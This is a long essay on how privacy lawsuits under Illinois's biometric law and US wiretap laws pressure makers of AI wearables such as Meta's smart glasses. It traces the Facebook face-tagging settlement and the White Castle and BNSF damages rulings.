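# Privacy lawsuits over AI wearables as a way of governing technology

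## How AI wearables record people and how the law puts a price on it

An AI wearable is a body-worn device with a microphone or camera whose recordings an AI model processes. Smart glasses are the most familiar kind, and others include pendants and pins that transcribe conversations. Meta (2026), which sells smart glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands, reports that millions of people use its glasses every day. The wearer has opened an account and accepted the maker's terms, but bystanders, meaning everyone else whose face or voice the device picks up, have not agreed to anything and often do not know the device is there.

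In the United States, much of the legal pressure on makers of AI wearables comes from private lawsuits. Many of these rely on biometric privacy laws, which cover numerical templates of faces and voices, and wiretap laws, which cover the interception of conversations. Both kinds of law are older than the devices. The main statutes of each kind give individuals a right to sue (a private right of action) and set statutory damages, a fixed sum that a winner can collect without proving financial loss. How well these laws fit an AI wearable depends on what happens to a recording after the device makes it, and on who agreed to each step.

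### The path of one recording

Meta's glasses are a good example because the company has published detailed notices about them and several pending suits concern them. Suppose a wearer sits in a café with a friend, looks at the menu and asks, "Hey Meta, what should I order?"

Saying the wake phrase or holding down the touchpad triggers recording on Meta's glasses, and a few commands, such as "pause music", need no wake phrase, according to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025). To catch a wake phrase, a device has to process sound before anyone has said it, usually with a small on-device detector that discards whatever does not match. Detectors make mistakes, which cause false activations, where the device records although nobody has said the phrase or pressed the button. Meta's customer page *Privacy, built in every pair* describes the glasses as "active on your command only", but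 the voice notice states that Meta also stores recordings from unintended activations, labels the ones it detects as "false wakes", and deletes those within 90 days of detection. In a proposed class action, one wearer claims that his glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*.

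Some features also let the glasses listen or film without a command each time. In a "live AI" session, the glasses listen continuously until the wearer pauses or ends it, according to Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a 2026 briefing for the retailer's sales staff. With autocapture, the wearer starts a session and the glasses then film short clips automatically. In one version, Meta AI picks the moments, according to Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses*.

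When someone in a café asks their glasses about a menu, the camera photographs the menu and whoever sits behind it. The microphone records the question and any background sound, so a friend's remark can end up in the same file. A white light on the frame blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery, but it stays off for the menu question. Meta explained in *Bystander Privacy* (2025) that the light would signal photos, videos and streaming but not the use of the camera for AI features, except on first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses, whose design keeps it on for both. Meta reasoned that people stop noticing a light that blinks too often, and that someone who wants a menu translated does not intend to keep or share a picture. Instead of using the light, Meta promised to remove key identifying information.

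The point about habituation is plausible. But the distinction turns on what the wearer intends, and bystanders may care more about where the picture goes. A gallery photo stays on the wearer's own devices by default. The picture behind an AI question goes to Meta. The light therefore announces the recording that stays with the wearer and not the one that leaves. (The Sunglass Hut briefing has the light staying on throughout a live AI session, which is hard to square with Meta's paper.)

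Under its privacy policy for wearables, Meta processes photos and videos when the wearer turns on cloud processing, uses the Meta AI service, or uploads the material to Facebook or Instagram (Meta, 2025). For live captions and translation, the glasses and the phone app process the audio themselves and delete it once the wearer has finished, which shows that a maker can build a listening feature without keeping the sound.

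Meta's systems turn the question into text, analyse the picture and send back an answer. Under the same policy, Meta may share the question or the photo with third parties. Meta promises on its customer page that it automatically blurs faces and licence plates in such pictures, but does not say whether this happens before or after the picture leaves the glasses.

How long Meta keeps data depends on the type. It keeps voice recordings and transcripts for up to a year unless the wearer deletes them. It also keeps the pictures it uses to answer AI questions, though these never appear in the wearer's camera roll, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* If wearers opt into cloud media, their photos stay on Meta's servers for 30 days. Meta (2025) sets no fixed term for sensor data about the device and its surroundings, and decides on retention "on a case-by-case basis".

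In human review, employees or contractors look at or listen to recordings, often to label them for AI training. Meta discloses in its voice notice that it uses "trained reviewers" and changes the pitch of the voices they hear. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Kenya were labelling footage from the glasses, and that some of it showed people undressing or using the toilet. Fortune (2026) quoted one worker as saying of the people who had made such videos, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." Meta says it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, and that it filters the data first to protect privacy.

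Training is the last step. Under the wearables policy, Meta may use pictures and voice recordings from the AI service to improve its products, including the models behind the service. It does not train on photos that stay in the wearer's gallery.

| Step | Did the wearer agree? | Could a bystander agree or refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yes, by speaking or pressing; not in a false activation | No |
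| Capture | Yes, with the command | Only by noticing the light and objecting; most AI questions give no light |
| Transmission | Yes, in the terms; AI questions do not work without it | No |
| Response | Yes, by asking | No |
| Storage | Partly: US wearers can delete voice recordings but cannot opt out of storage | No; only the wearer's account gives access |
| Human review | In the terms, though some wearers deny that they understood this | No |
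| Training | In the terms | No |

A maker's best defence against its own customers is that they agreed to its use of their data. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over voiceprints (numerical templates of a voice that can identify a speaker) because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up for an account. Wearers who sue over smart glasses therefore challenge the quality of their consent. Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026) describes one such complaint, which contrasts slogans like "designed for privacy, controlled by you" with the human review that buyers say they knew nothing about.

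If a bystander sues, the maker has no sign-up to cite as consent. Meta leaves this problem to the wearer, whom the Sunglass Hut briefing makes "responsible for getting consent" from other people. A wearer can hardly get consent from a room full of strangers, and cannot get it at all for a recording they never meant to start.

### What the statutes require

The strictest of the laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA. It covers a "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry", and any information derived from one of these and used to identify someone. Photographs are excluded, so lawsuits usually dispute whether the company extracted a faceprint or voiceprint from an image or recording. That can be hard to settle early in a case. In the suit covered by Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy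 Claims*, a judge let an Illinois woman's claims proceed because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her voice in a form that could identify her.

Before a private entity collects a biometric identifier, the Act requires it to tell the subject in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier, for what specific purpose, and for how long. It must also receive a "written release" from the subject, which since an August 2024 amendment can be an electronic signature. Anyone who holds such data must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The Act bars the sale of the data and restricts its disclosure to others.

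BIPA's duty covers "a person's or a customer's" identifier, so it protects people who have no dealings with the company. The release must come from the subject or the subject's legal representative, so a wearer cannot sign for bystanders. BIPA therefore works almost as a ban in Illinois on glasses that recognise faces in public, because a company cannot get a release from every passer-by. And since "private entity" includes "any individual", a wearer who ran face recognition on passers-by might be liable too.

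"Any person aggrieved" by a violation can sue. A plaintiff who wins may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher, plus legal fees and an injunction. The August 2024 amendment limited repeated collection from the same person by the same method to one recovery, after a dispute over whether each scan was a separate violation.

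Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968 with telephones and hidden microphones in mind. Its central provision, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), punishes anyone who "intentionally intercepts" such a communication. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act, face-to-face speech is covered only if the speaker shows "an expectation that such communication is not subject to interception" and the circumstances justify that expectation. Under the Act's large exception for one-party consent, people may record a conversation if they are a party to it or if one party "has given prior consent", unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort.

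In the café, this exception defeats most federal claims because the wearer is a party to the conversation with the friend and wanted the device to listen. It does not cover the conversation of the strangers behind them, in which the wearer takes no part, but the strangers may struggle to show a justified expectation of privacy in a crowded room. The exception is weakest when the device activates by accident at home. If the wearer is silent or in another room, nobody in the conversation has agreed to be recorded. The maker will probably reply that an accident is not an intentional interception.

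Under the damages section of the U.S. Code, the court "may" award a successful plaintiff either actual damages plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $100 per day of violation or $10,000, whichever is greater. The word "may" allows the judge to award less, or nothing.

Federal wiretap law sets a minimum, and states can demand more, according to a summary by the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department. California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) punishes anyone who records "without the consent of all parties to a confidential communication", in the words of section 632 of the California Penal Code (2024). Under this all-party consent rule, the wearer needs the friend's consent too. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party "desires it to be confined to the parties thereto". It is not confidential if it takes place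 at a public gathering, or where the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. A talk in the friend's kitchen would almost certainly be confidential, while one at a café table might or might not be. Section 632 also exempts an individual whom all parties know to be recording, so a capture light helps the wearer if everyone notices and understands it. For calls on mobile and cordless phones, section 632.7 of the California Penal Code (2023) requires everyone's consent without mentioning confidentiality.

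Section 637.2 of the California Penal Code sets damages at $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater, and plaintiffs do not have to show any actual damage. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, notes that the legislature added the words "per violation" in January 2017, and that courts have disagreed about how to calculate damages for earlier conduct. A second dispute is over who the eavesdropper is when a company's software does the recording, and in particular whether the company counts as an outsider to the conversation merely because it could use the recording for its own purposes.

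BIPA and wiretap claims are statutory, meaning a legislature wrote the duty and set the amount of damages. Plaintiffs usually add common-law claims, which rest on judges' past decisions. The usual one is intrusion upon seclusion, a highly offensive invasion of someone's private affairs, for which the plaintiff has to persuade a jury of what the harm is worth. Tort exposure here means everything a company can expect to lose to private suits, under both statutes and common law. Lawyers often reserve the word "tort" for common-law claims, but a device maker budgeting for lawsuits has no reason to separate the two.

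### How a class action multiplies a small sum

A bystander with a $1,000 claim will seldom find it worthwhile to sue one of the world's largest companies alone. A class action solves this by letting one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but it has to meet several requirements before it becomes a serious threat to the defendant.

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must first have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Plaintiffs seeking statutory damages do not have to prove a financial loss, but they still need a concrete injury, so defendants often argue that nobody was really hurt. In a suit over Flo, a period-tracking app that allegedly passed users' health details to Meta and Google, the judge rejected that argument because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged the disclosure of private information,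 according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The content of the data can decide a case at this early stage. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reported that another judge dismissed a suit over Meta's tracking software on the website of California's motor vehicle department because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing.

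Class certification is the judge's decision on whether a case can go forward for the whole group. The group must be large, and the questions its members share must outweigh the ones that differ from person to person. It also helps if the members can be identified. In a suit against the health website WebMD, the court relied on the company's own list of newsletter subscribers, which included more than 500,000 email addresses linked to video viewing. Wearers and bystanders are in very different positions, because a maker has an account record for every wearer but no list of the people who sat near them. Whether a conversation was confidential may also vary from one recording to the next. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* reported that a proposed class of bystanders in the consolidated litigation over Meta's glasses is raising the question of how far privacy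 law protects non-users.

Once a judge has certified a class, the arithmetic changes. A rough formula for what a maker stands to lose is:

exposure = people × violations counted × sum per violation × chance of losing

A hypothetical company sells a note-taking pendant that uses voiceprints to tell speakers apart. It has 10,000 wearers in Illinois, who all signed an electronic release during set-up. Each has recorded three other people who signed nothing, for a total of 30,000 bystanders. At one violation each and $1,000 per violation, a complete defeat would cost the company $30 million. If its lawyers put the chance of losing at 10%, the expected loss is $3 million. A finding of recklessness would raise the sum per violation to $5,000 and the expected loss to $15 million. If a court instead counted every recording separately, and the pendant had recorded each bystander 50 times, a complete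 defeat at $1,000 per violation would cost $1.5 billion, and the expected loss would be $150 million. The first and last cases involve the same number of people and the same conduct, and differ only in how the court counts violations.

The example also helps explain why almost no case reaches a verdict. Weak suits are dismissed early. Suits that fail at certification shrink to a few individual claims that are rarely worth a trial. In the rest, a trial carries a small chance of a ruinous loss for the company and a large chance that the plaintiffs' lawyers, who typically work for a share of the recovery, will earn nothing. The pendant maker might gladly pay $5 million, more than its calculated exposure, to avoid the legal bills and a 10% chance of losing $30 million. So the two sides settle. The company pays into a fund for the class, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and sometimes accepts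 conduct terms that require it to change its practices. The judge must approve the deal.

The Flo case shows the pressure to settle. Google settled two weeks before the trial, and Flo Health settled during it. Only Meta stayed to the end, and in August 2025 the jury found that it had violated section 632, a result the IAPP calls rare. Because most defendants settle, the public record of these disputes contains many allegations and payments but very few findings that a product broke the law.

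### What the cases can test

If companies weigh expected damages against what a feature earns, we should expect one of three responses. A maker can reduce the number of people who could claim damages by switching the feature off in Illinois. It can reduce its chance of losing by asking for a release, making the capture light harder to miss, or processing speech on the device and deleting it. It can also decide that the feature earns more than the suits cost, pay the damages, and keep the feature unchanged. The cases over photo tagging, voice assistants, note-taking software and smart glasses are evidence of which response companies choose, and of whether the threat of damages changes products more than regulators do.

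It will be difficult to separate the causes of changes to a product, because a product challenged in court is usually criticized elsewhere too. In the Flo case, the court observed that Meta had restricted the health data it took in "only on the heels of bad press". Regulation has clearly affected the glasses in at least one way. Engadget reports that stricter privacy law lets wearers in the European Union refuse to have Meta store their voice recordings, while wearers in the United States have lost that option, even though they can sue for thousands of dollars per violation.

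## Facebook's photo tagging: the first large biometric settlement

Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, was the first company to pay a very large sum under BIPA. The case concerned a photo-tagging feature rather than a wearable, but the feature analysed pictures that one person had taken of others, as face recognition in smart glasses would. The company eventually switched it off everywhere. Two public authorities also pursued Facebook over the same technology, so the results of these actions can be compared.

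### How Tag Suggestions made faceprints

Facebook let users tag a friend in a photo, which attached the friend's name and a link to their profile. In late 2010 and 2011, it rolled out Tag Suggestions, which proposed the names automatically. Judge James Donato, who handled the Illinois users' lawsuit in a federal district court in California, explained the feature in a 2018 order on class certification.

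When someone uploaded a photo, Facebook's software looked for faces and adjusted each one to a standard size and orientation. It then computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that image of the face, and compared it with a database of "face templates". Each template was a string of numbers, calculated from photos of one user, that marked the boundary between that user's signatures and everyone else's. If a new signature fell inside the boundary, Facebook suggested that user's name. Facebook estimated that the software computed signatures for about 76% of the faces in photos, and that in 2014 it could match about 67% of the faces it detected to a user.

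Facebook kept the templates but said it did not store the signatures. It made a template for users who had appeared in at least one tag, had not opted out, and met some further criteria. It could therefore scan the face of a stranger in the background without having a template for them. The uploader started the process, and the other people in the picture did not have to do anything or even know about it.

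In 2015 three Illinois users, Nimesh Patel, Adam Pezen and Carlo Licata, sued Facebook on behalf of others in the state. They alleged that it had collected scans of their face geometry without the written notice and release that BIPA requires, and without a public schedule for destroying the data. Facebook answered that its user agreement and data policy had given notice and obtained consent. It also argued that a clause in the agreement made California law apply, which would have ended the BIPA claims. After a hearing, Donato ruled that Illinois law governed. If he had applied California law, a company could have avoided BIPA by adding a similar clause to its terms of service.

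### Standing and the size of the class

Facebook's main defence was that the plaintiffs had no standing in federal court because they complained only of procedural violations and could show no "real-world harms", such as trouble at work or even anxiety. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected this argument in August 2019. Ikuta (2019) explained in *Patel v. Facebook* that the court first asked whether the legislature had written the BIPA rules to protect a concrete interest or merely to lay down a procedure. It then asked whether the alleged violations had harmed that interest or put it at real risk.

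On the first point, the judges drew on the long history of privacy claims in American courts and on the dangers of a stored template. Facebook could use one to find a person in any of the hundreds of millions of photos uploaded each day and to work out where that person had been. The judges thought it likely that a template could one day identify someone from a surveillance picture taken in the street. On the second point, they contrasted the case with one about a garage that had printed a credit card's expiry date on a receipt. Only the cardholder saw that receipt, so the violation exposed nothing. The judges reasoned that making a template without consent was the harm BIPA was meant to prevent. The Illinois Supreme Court had already held, in a case about a theme park that took a boy's thumbprint for his season pass, that people can sue under BIPA without showing any injury beyond the violation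 itself.

Facebook also challenged the class. The plaintiffs had first proposed to include every Illinois user whose face appeared in an uploaded photo. Donato refused, because the software failed to process about a quarter of faces and Facebook could not reliably tell whether it had ever computed a signature from a given photo. He certified a narrower class of Illinois users for whom Facebook had "created and stored a face template" after June 7, 2011. That left out anyone whose face Facebook had scanned but not stored, including people with no Facebook account. Bystanders who sue over smart glasses would face the same problem. A maker that computes a faceprint and immediately deletes it may still have collected biometric data under BIPA. The deletion protects bystanders, but it may leave no record of whose faces were scanned, which makes it harder for them to sue as a group.

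Facebook next argued that it scanned faces on servers outside Illinois, while Illinois statutes generally apply only to events that occur "primarily and substantially" within the state. The Ninth Circuit did not decide where a BIPA violation takes place. It held that the answer would be the same for the whole class, so the question did not prevent certification, and that Donato could decertify the class later if this proved wrong. Finally, Facebook objected that damages could reach billions of dollars. The judges found nothing in BIPA's text or history to suggest that legislators would have objected to a large award.

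The Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal. None of this established that Facebook had broken the law, because at that stage courts presume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. EPIC (2019), a privacy group that had filed a brief against Facebook, overstated the ruling by describing it as a finding that Facebook had violated the statute.

### The deal the judge refused and the one he approved

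With a trial approaching, the two sides agreed to settle for $550 million. Facebook estimated that the class had about 6.9 million members, so BIPA's minimum of $1,000 each came to $6.9 billion, and the settlement was about 8% of that. Donato rejected it. Orrick's *Court approves $650 million biometric privacy class action settlement* (2021) quotes his worry about "an unduly steep discount on statutory damages". He also doubted that Facebook would have to meaningfully change its product, and he thought the class was giving up too many claims, including some against Instagram and WhatsApp, which had not used the feature.

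Facebook then added $100 million, and Donato approved the new deal in February 2021. His order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), awarded $97.5 million, or 15% of the fund, to the three law firms for the class and $5,000 to each of the three named plaintiffs. The firms had asked for $110 million, which Donato calculated as $3,654 for each hour they had worked on the case. After costs, roughly $550 million remained for the claimants, who numbered 1,571,608 by mid-December 2020.

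Each claimant could therefore expect at least $345, about a third of the statutory minimum. The payments were that large only because most of the class did not claim. If all 6.9 million members had claimed, each would have received about $80. Still, the claims rate of about 22% was far above the 4% to 9% typical of consumer class actions. Facebook notified members inside its own app as well as by email, and a behavioural economist advised the parties on the claim form. Anyone who tried to leave the website without claiming had to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to others. A device maker could not notify a class of bystanders so thoroughly.

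Objectors said the class should have held out for more. They assumed a 15% chance of winning at trial and calculated that the case was worth about $1.88 billion. Donato replied that such percentages were a "robe of pseudo-science", and that few lawyers would fund a long trial with an 85% chance of losing. He has a point about the precision of the figures, but a company deciding whether to settle still has to make some such estimate. On the simplest assumption, one negligent violation per person, and before counting legal fees, paying $650 million made sense for Facebook if it put its chance of losing above about 9%.

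The jury would have had to decide whether the location of Facebook's servers put its conduct outside BIPA's reach, and whether the software scanned "face geometry" or only used photographs, which the Act excludes. It would also have had to decide whether users had consented and whether Facebook had honestly believed it was complying. Losing on any one of these questions could have left the class with nothing. Even a complete victory would have been risky, because other courts had suggested that an enormous statutory award might violate the defendant's right to due process. Donato thought one could argue that Illinois legislators had never intended BIPA to produce an award of several billion dollars, although the Ninth Circuit had seen no sign of such a limit.

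The revised conduct terms were more specific than the first version. Facebook had to turn off face recognition for all users who had not opted in. It also had to delete class members' face templates unless they gave express consent after a separate explanation of how the templates would be used. Templates of class members who had been inactive for three years had to be deleted too. The settlement was about Illinois, but Facebook's product manager for face recognition testified that the change to an opt-in setting would be "global".

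### The federal order and the Texas settlement

By then Facebook had already made a similar promise to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. In July 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion civil penalty after an investigation that was mostly about outside apps collecting data about their users' friends. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook had allowed this in breach of an order it had accepted in 2012. Face recognition was one of six counts. The Department of Justice (2019), which filed the case for the agency, alleged that Facebook had implied to about 60 million users that they could "turn on" face recognition, when it was already on by default. The penalty covered all the counts together, so it is not possible to tell how much of it was for faceprints.

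The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) barred Facebook from making new templates for users who still had the old "Tag Suggestions" setting and gave the company 90 days from the order's effective date to delete their existing templates. Both rules applied unless Facebook explained the use clearly, outside its general privacy policy, and obtained express consent. For the next 20 years, Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product and write a report on any that involved biometric data. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. A federal judge entered the order in April 2020.

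Texas acted last, under its Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act of 2009, which requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing face geometry for commercial purposes. Unlike BIPA, the Act can be enforced only by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state sued in February 2022, alleging that Facebook had captured biometric data "billions of times", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Platforms to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Lawsuit* (2024). Meta argued that it had given users "clear notice" and control, Fox Business reported in *Facebook parent Meta settles Texas lawsuit for $1.4B*. The two sides settled in May 2024, just over a week before the trial was due to start (Torralva, *Texas Obtains $1.4B Settlement From Meta over Facial Recognition Data*, 2024).

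Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years without admitting wrongdoing. The money goes to the state, not to the Texans whose faces Facebook had scanned. Meta had already ended the feature before Texas sued, so conduct terms could change little. George and Newman (2024), lawyers at Haynes Boone, describe a procedure for notice and dispute resolution before any future suit over biometrics.

| | Illinois class action | FTC | Texas |
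|---|---|---|---|
| Sued | 2015 | 2019 | 2022 |
| Sum | $650 million | $5 billion, for six counts | $1.4 billion over five years |
| Share of Facebook's 2018 revenue | 1.2% | 9% | 2.5% |
| Recipient | Class members who claimed, and their lawyers | US Treasury | State of Texas |
| Terms on faceprints | Off unless the user agrees; delete class members' templates without consent | Delete templates of users on the old setting without consent; review new products | Procedure for future disputes |

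The FTC gives Facebook's 2018 revenue as $55.8 billion. At that rate, the company took in the equivalent of the Illinois settlement in a little over four days, the Texas settlement in nine, and the federal penalty in about a month. Its revenue was much higher by 2021 and 2024, so these comparisons overstate the burden of the Illinois and Texas settlements. All three sums are much smaller than the roughly $18 billion that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay US states and territories over its treatment of young users (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

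### Why Facebook switched it off

Facebook changed the feature in two stages. The first came in September 2019, when *An Update About Face Recognition on Facebook* (Narayanan, 2019) announced that a broader face recognition setting would replace Tag Suggestions. People who did not yet have the new setting would get a notice, and if they did nothing, Facebook would not recognise them. EPIC presented the change as a response to the Ninth Circuit's ruling a month earlier.

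The FTC order, which Facebook had signed in July, is a better explanation. It dealt with people on the old Tag Suggestions setting, nearly the same group that received the notice. Consumer Reports had also found in May 2019 that the newer setting was missing from some accounts, which left their owners with no obvious way to turn the technology off. The Ninth Circuit's ruling may have added urgency, but Facebook had already promised the substance of the change.

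The private suit probably added to the protections in the FTC order. Gizmodo Australia reported that users who already had the newer setting did not get a notice, so face recognition could have stayed on for people who had never chosen it. The class settlement required Facebook to turn it off for everyone who had not actively agreed, and the FTC order had no equivalent for those users. Donato obtained that term by refusing the first deal.

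The second stage was the shutdown, announced on November 2, 2021, by Jerome Pesenti, the company's vice president of artificial intelligence. Facebook would stop recognising faces in photos and delete more than a billion templates. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) cited "growing societal concerns" and said that regulators were "still in the process of providing a clear set of rules". He did not mention the Illinois suit or the FTC order. His remark about regulators is odd, because the FTC had given Facebook a fairly exact rule about templates two years earlier. It makes more sense if he meant future rules, since the United States had no general federal law on face recognition and the company could not know what one would require.

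Facebook was under several kinds of pressure at the time:

- Donato had approved the Illinois settlement eight months earlier, and claims against Instagram and WhatsApp remained open.
- The FTC order required the company to keep reviewing its use of biometric data and to get fresh consent for new uses of templates.
- Texas had a biometric law with much higher penalties than BIPA's, and would sue three months later.
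- Critics feared misuse of face recognition by governments and police, and The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition* noted that Amazon had extended its ban on police use of its own system that May.
- Facebook was in the middle of a scandal over leaked internal documents. The commentator Bernoff saw the shutdown as an attempt to win back some goodwill.

The timing suggests that damages alone did not lead Facebook to end face recognition. The class settlement allowed Facebook to keep the feature for users who opted in, and it did. More than a third of its daily users had opted in by the time of the shutdown. The cheapest way to avoid liability under BIPA would have been to switch the feature off only in Illinois, but Facebook also ended it in countries where no American could sue over it. This suggests that Facebook was concerned about its reputation or feared regulation more broadly.

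BIPA could still have influenced Facebook's decision to shut the system down. To find the people who had opted in, the software had to examine the other faces in a photo too, and those people might not have agreed to it. The settlement released the claims of users with stored templates, but people without templates were not in the class, so Facebook still risked claims from them. An opt-in setting could not remove that risk, but shutting the system down did. Pesenti did not give this as a reason, so its role in the decision is a guess. A maker of face-recognising glasses would have the same problem with bystanders.

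The shutdown was also narrower than the headline number suggests. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher quoted in *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (Tsai, 2021), noted that the company was deleting the scans but keeping DeepFace, its face recognition model. The face recognition terms of the class settlement and the FTC order covered templates, not the model. Pesenti also left open recognition that runs on a person's own device and spoke of exploring it for "future computing platforms and devices", some years before Meta's work on face recognition for its glasses.

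The private suit produced the $650 million settlement, the precedent on standing, and part of the opt-in rule. It was not the sole cause of the shutdown, and the Texas suit came too late to be a cause, although fear of such a suit may have played a part. The larger payment to Texas shows that a public enforcer can make biometric violations expensive without a private right of action. But Texas had its law for 13 years before an attorney general used it, and by then private plaintiffs in Illinois had spent years showing that such a case could survive in court.

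## White Castle and BNSF: how damages are counted

Many of those Illinois plaintiffs were workers who had to press a finger to a scanner to start a shift or open a pay slip. Few of their employers sold technology, but the rulings the workers won also apply to companies that sell AI wearables. Those rulings determine who can sue under BIPA, how old a claim can be, and how many times a company owes statutory damages to the same person.

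### From one thumbprint to $17 billion

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the theme-park case cited in the Facebook litigation, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people can sue over the violation alone. It reasoned that legislators had meant to prevent problems with biometric data "before they occur", so it made little sense to make people wait until someone misused a thumbprint. The decision sped up class-action filings, according to *Illinois Supreme Court Clarifies Accrual for Illinois Biometric Privacy Act Claims*, a note on a later case by the law firm Sidley. Plaintiffs filed more than 1,700 BIPA suits between 2019 and mid-2023, according to supporters of the fast-food chain White Castle, who added that no plaintiff in them had alleged a data breach or identity theft. Justice David Overstreet repeated both points in a dissent, abridged in the Washington Legal Foundation's *Cothron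 v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023).

The next ruling concerned time limits. Jorome Tims had sued the trucking company Black Horse Carriers over a fingerprint-scanning time clock. Wilson Elser's *Illinois Supreme Court Holds Five-Year Statute of Limitations Applies* explains that a lower court had allowed five years for claims about consent, retention policies and data security, but only one year for claims about selling or disclosing the data. In February 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed five years for all of them, disappointing companies and insurers that had hoped for a one-year limit. Five years covers the whole life of most AI wearables on sale today.

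Two weeks later the same court decided *Cothron v. White Castle*. Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, alleged that from 2008 to 2018 White Castle made its staff scan their fingerprints to open computers and pay stubs without getting the consent BIPA requires. She sued in December 2018. White Castle replied that she was too late, because any violation had happened only at her first scan after the Act took effect in 2008. Whether she had sued in time therefore depended on how violations were counted. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, found both sides' readings of the Act reasonable and asked the Illinois Supreme Court to choose.

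Under BIPA a company may not collect biometric data "unless it first" informs the person and gets a release. White Castle took "first" to mean only the initial collection. By four votes to three, the court held that the word refers to the company's duty to get consent beforehand, so each scan without consent is a violation, as is each transmission of a scan to an outside company. The Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023), a summary for state lawmakers, also describes the view of the dissenters, who argued that BIPA protects people's control over their biometric data and that a person loses that control only the first time a company takes it.

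White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 current and former employees could claim more than $17 billion. People often attribute this figure to the court because the majority repeated it. By Overstreet's arithmetic, someone who scanned a finger once each working day for the computer and once a week for a pay stub would make about 1,500 scans in five years. At $1,000 per scan, that is $1.5 million per employee and about $14 billion for the class, so White Castle's estimate seems to assume the lower rate for negligence. At the $5,000 rate for reckless or intentional violations, the same class could claim about $71 billion.

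The majority wrote that concerns about excessive awards "are best addressed by the legislature" and suggested that lawmakers clarify what they had intended. It also described damages under BIPA as "discretionary rather than mandatory". Amundsen Davis' *BIPA’s Discretionary Damages in Practice* quotes its statement that a trial court could choose an award that compensated the class and deterred future violations "without destroying defendant's business". But the majority gave no criteria for choosing the amount, and Overstreet objected that a company could not tell whether it would pay nothing or face ruin. The discretion is also of limited use to companies that settle before trial, as most do, because no court exercises it in their cases.

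In the two months after the ruling, BIPA filings in Illinois circuit courts rose by 65%, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Overstreet cited.

### BNSF and the price of 45,600 fingerprints

A BIPA class had already won at trial when the court decided Cothron's case. In *Rogers v. BNSF Railway*, truck drivers accused the freight railway of unlawfully collecting their fingerprints. *New Trial Sought Following $228 Million Judgment In Landmark BIPA Class Action* (Maatman, Riley and Karasik, 2022) reports that after a week-long trial in Chicago, the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver in the class. Judge Matthew Kennelly multiplied that number by $5,000 and entered judgment for $228 million.

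Both sides challenged the award. BNSF argued that it was unconstitutional because no driver had suffered actual harm, according to *BNSF Seeks New Trial After First Ever BIPA Jury Verdict* (Kays and Riley, 2022). In November 2022 the drivers asked Kennelly to count 136,800 violations, or three per driver, which would have tripled the award to $684 million. According to the law firm Lewis Brisbois, they also wanted to argue to a jury that BNSF had committed 1,171,608 violations, which at $5,000 each would have come to almost $5.9 billion.

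On June 30, 2023, Kennelly upheld the finding that BNSF had broken the law but threw out the $228 million award. He also refused to let the drivers pursue damages per scan. Insurance Journal (2023) reported his reasoning that damages under BIPA were discretionary, so BNSF was entitled to have a jury set the amount. He took the point about discretion from the majority in *Cothron*, the decision that most alarmed Illinois businesses.

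The new trial never took place because BNSF agreed in 2024 to settle for $75 million, about a third of the original award. Before legal fees, that is roughly $1,645 per driver, compared with about $94 per class member in Facebook's $650 million settlement. Much of the difference is probably because Facebook could still have won at trial, whereas BNSF had already lost on liability and, short of an appeal, could argue only about the amount.

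### One recovery per person

The Illinois legislature took up the court's suggestion in an amendment that took effect on August 2, 2024. The amendment limits a person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data, and Privacy World's *Seventh Circuit Holds Amendment Decreasing BIPA Exposure Applies Retroactively* (2026) notes that the limit also covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient. Damages can still grow with the number of recipients. A company that takes a faceprint without consent and sends it to two outside vendors could owe the same person three recoveries, one for the collection and one for each vendor. If its glasses also took a voiceprint, a plaintiff could argue for more, because a voiceprint and a faceprint are different identifiers.

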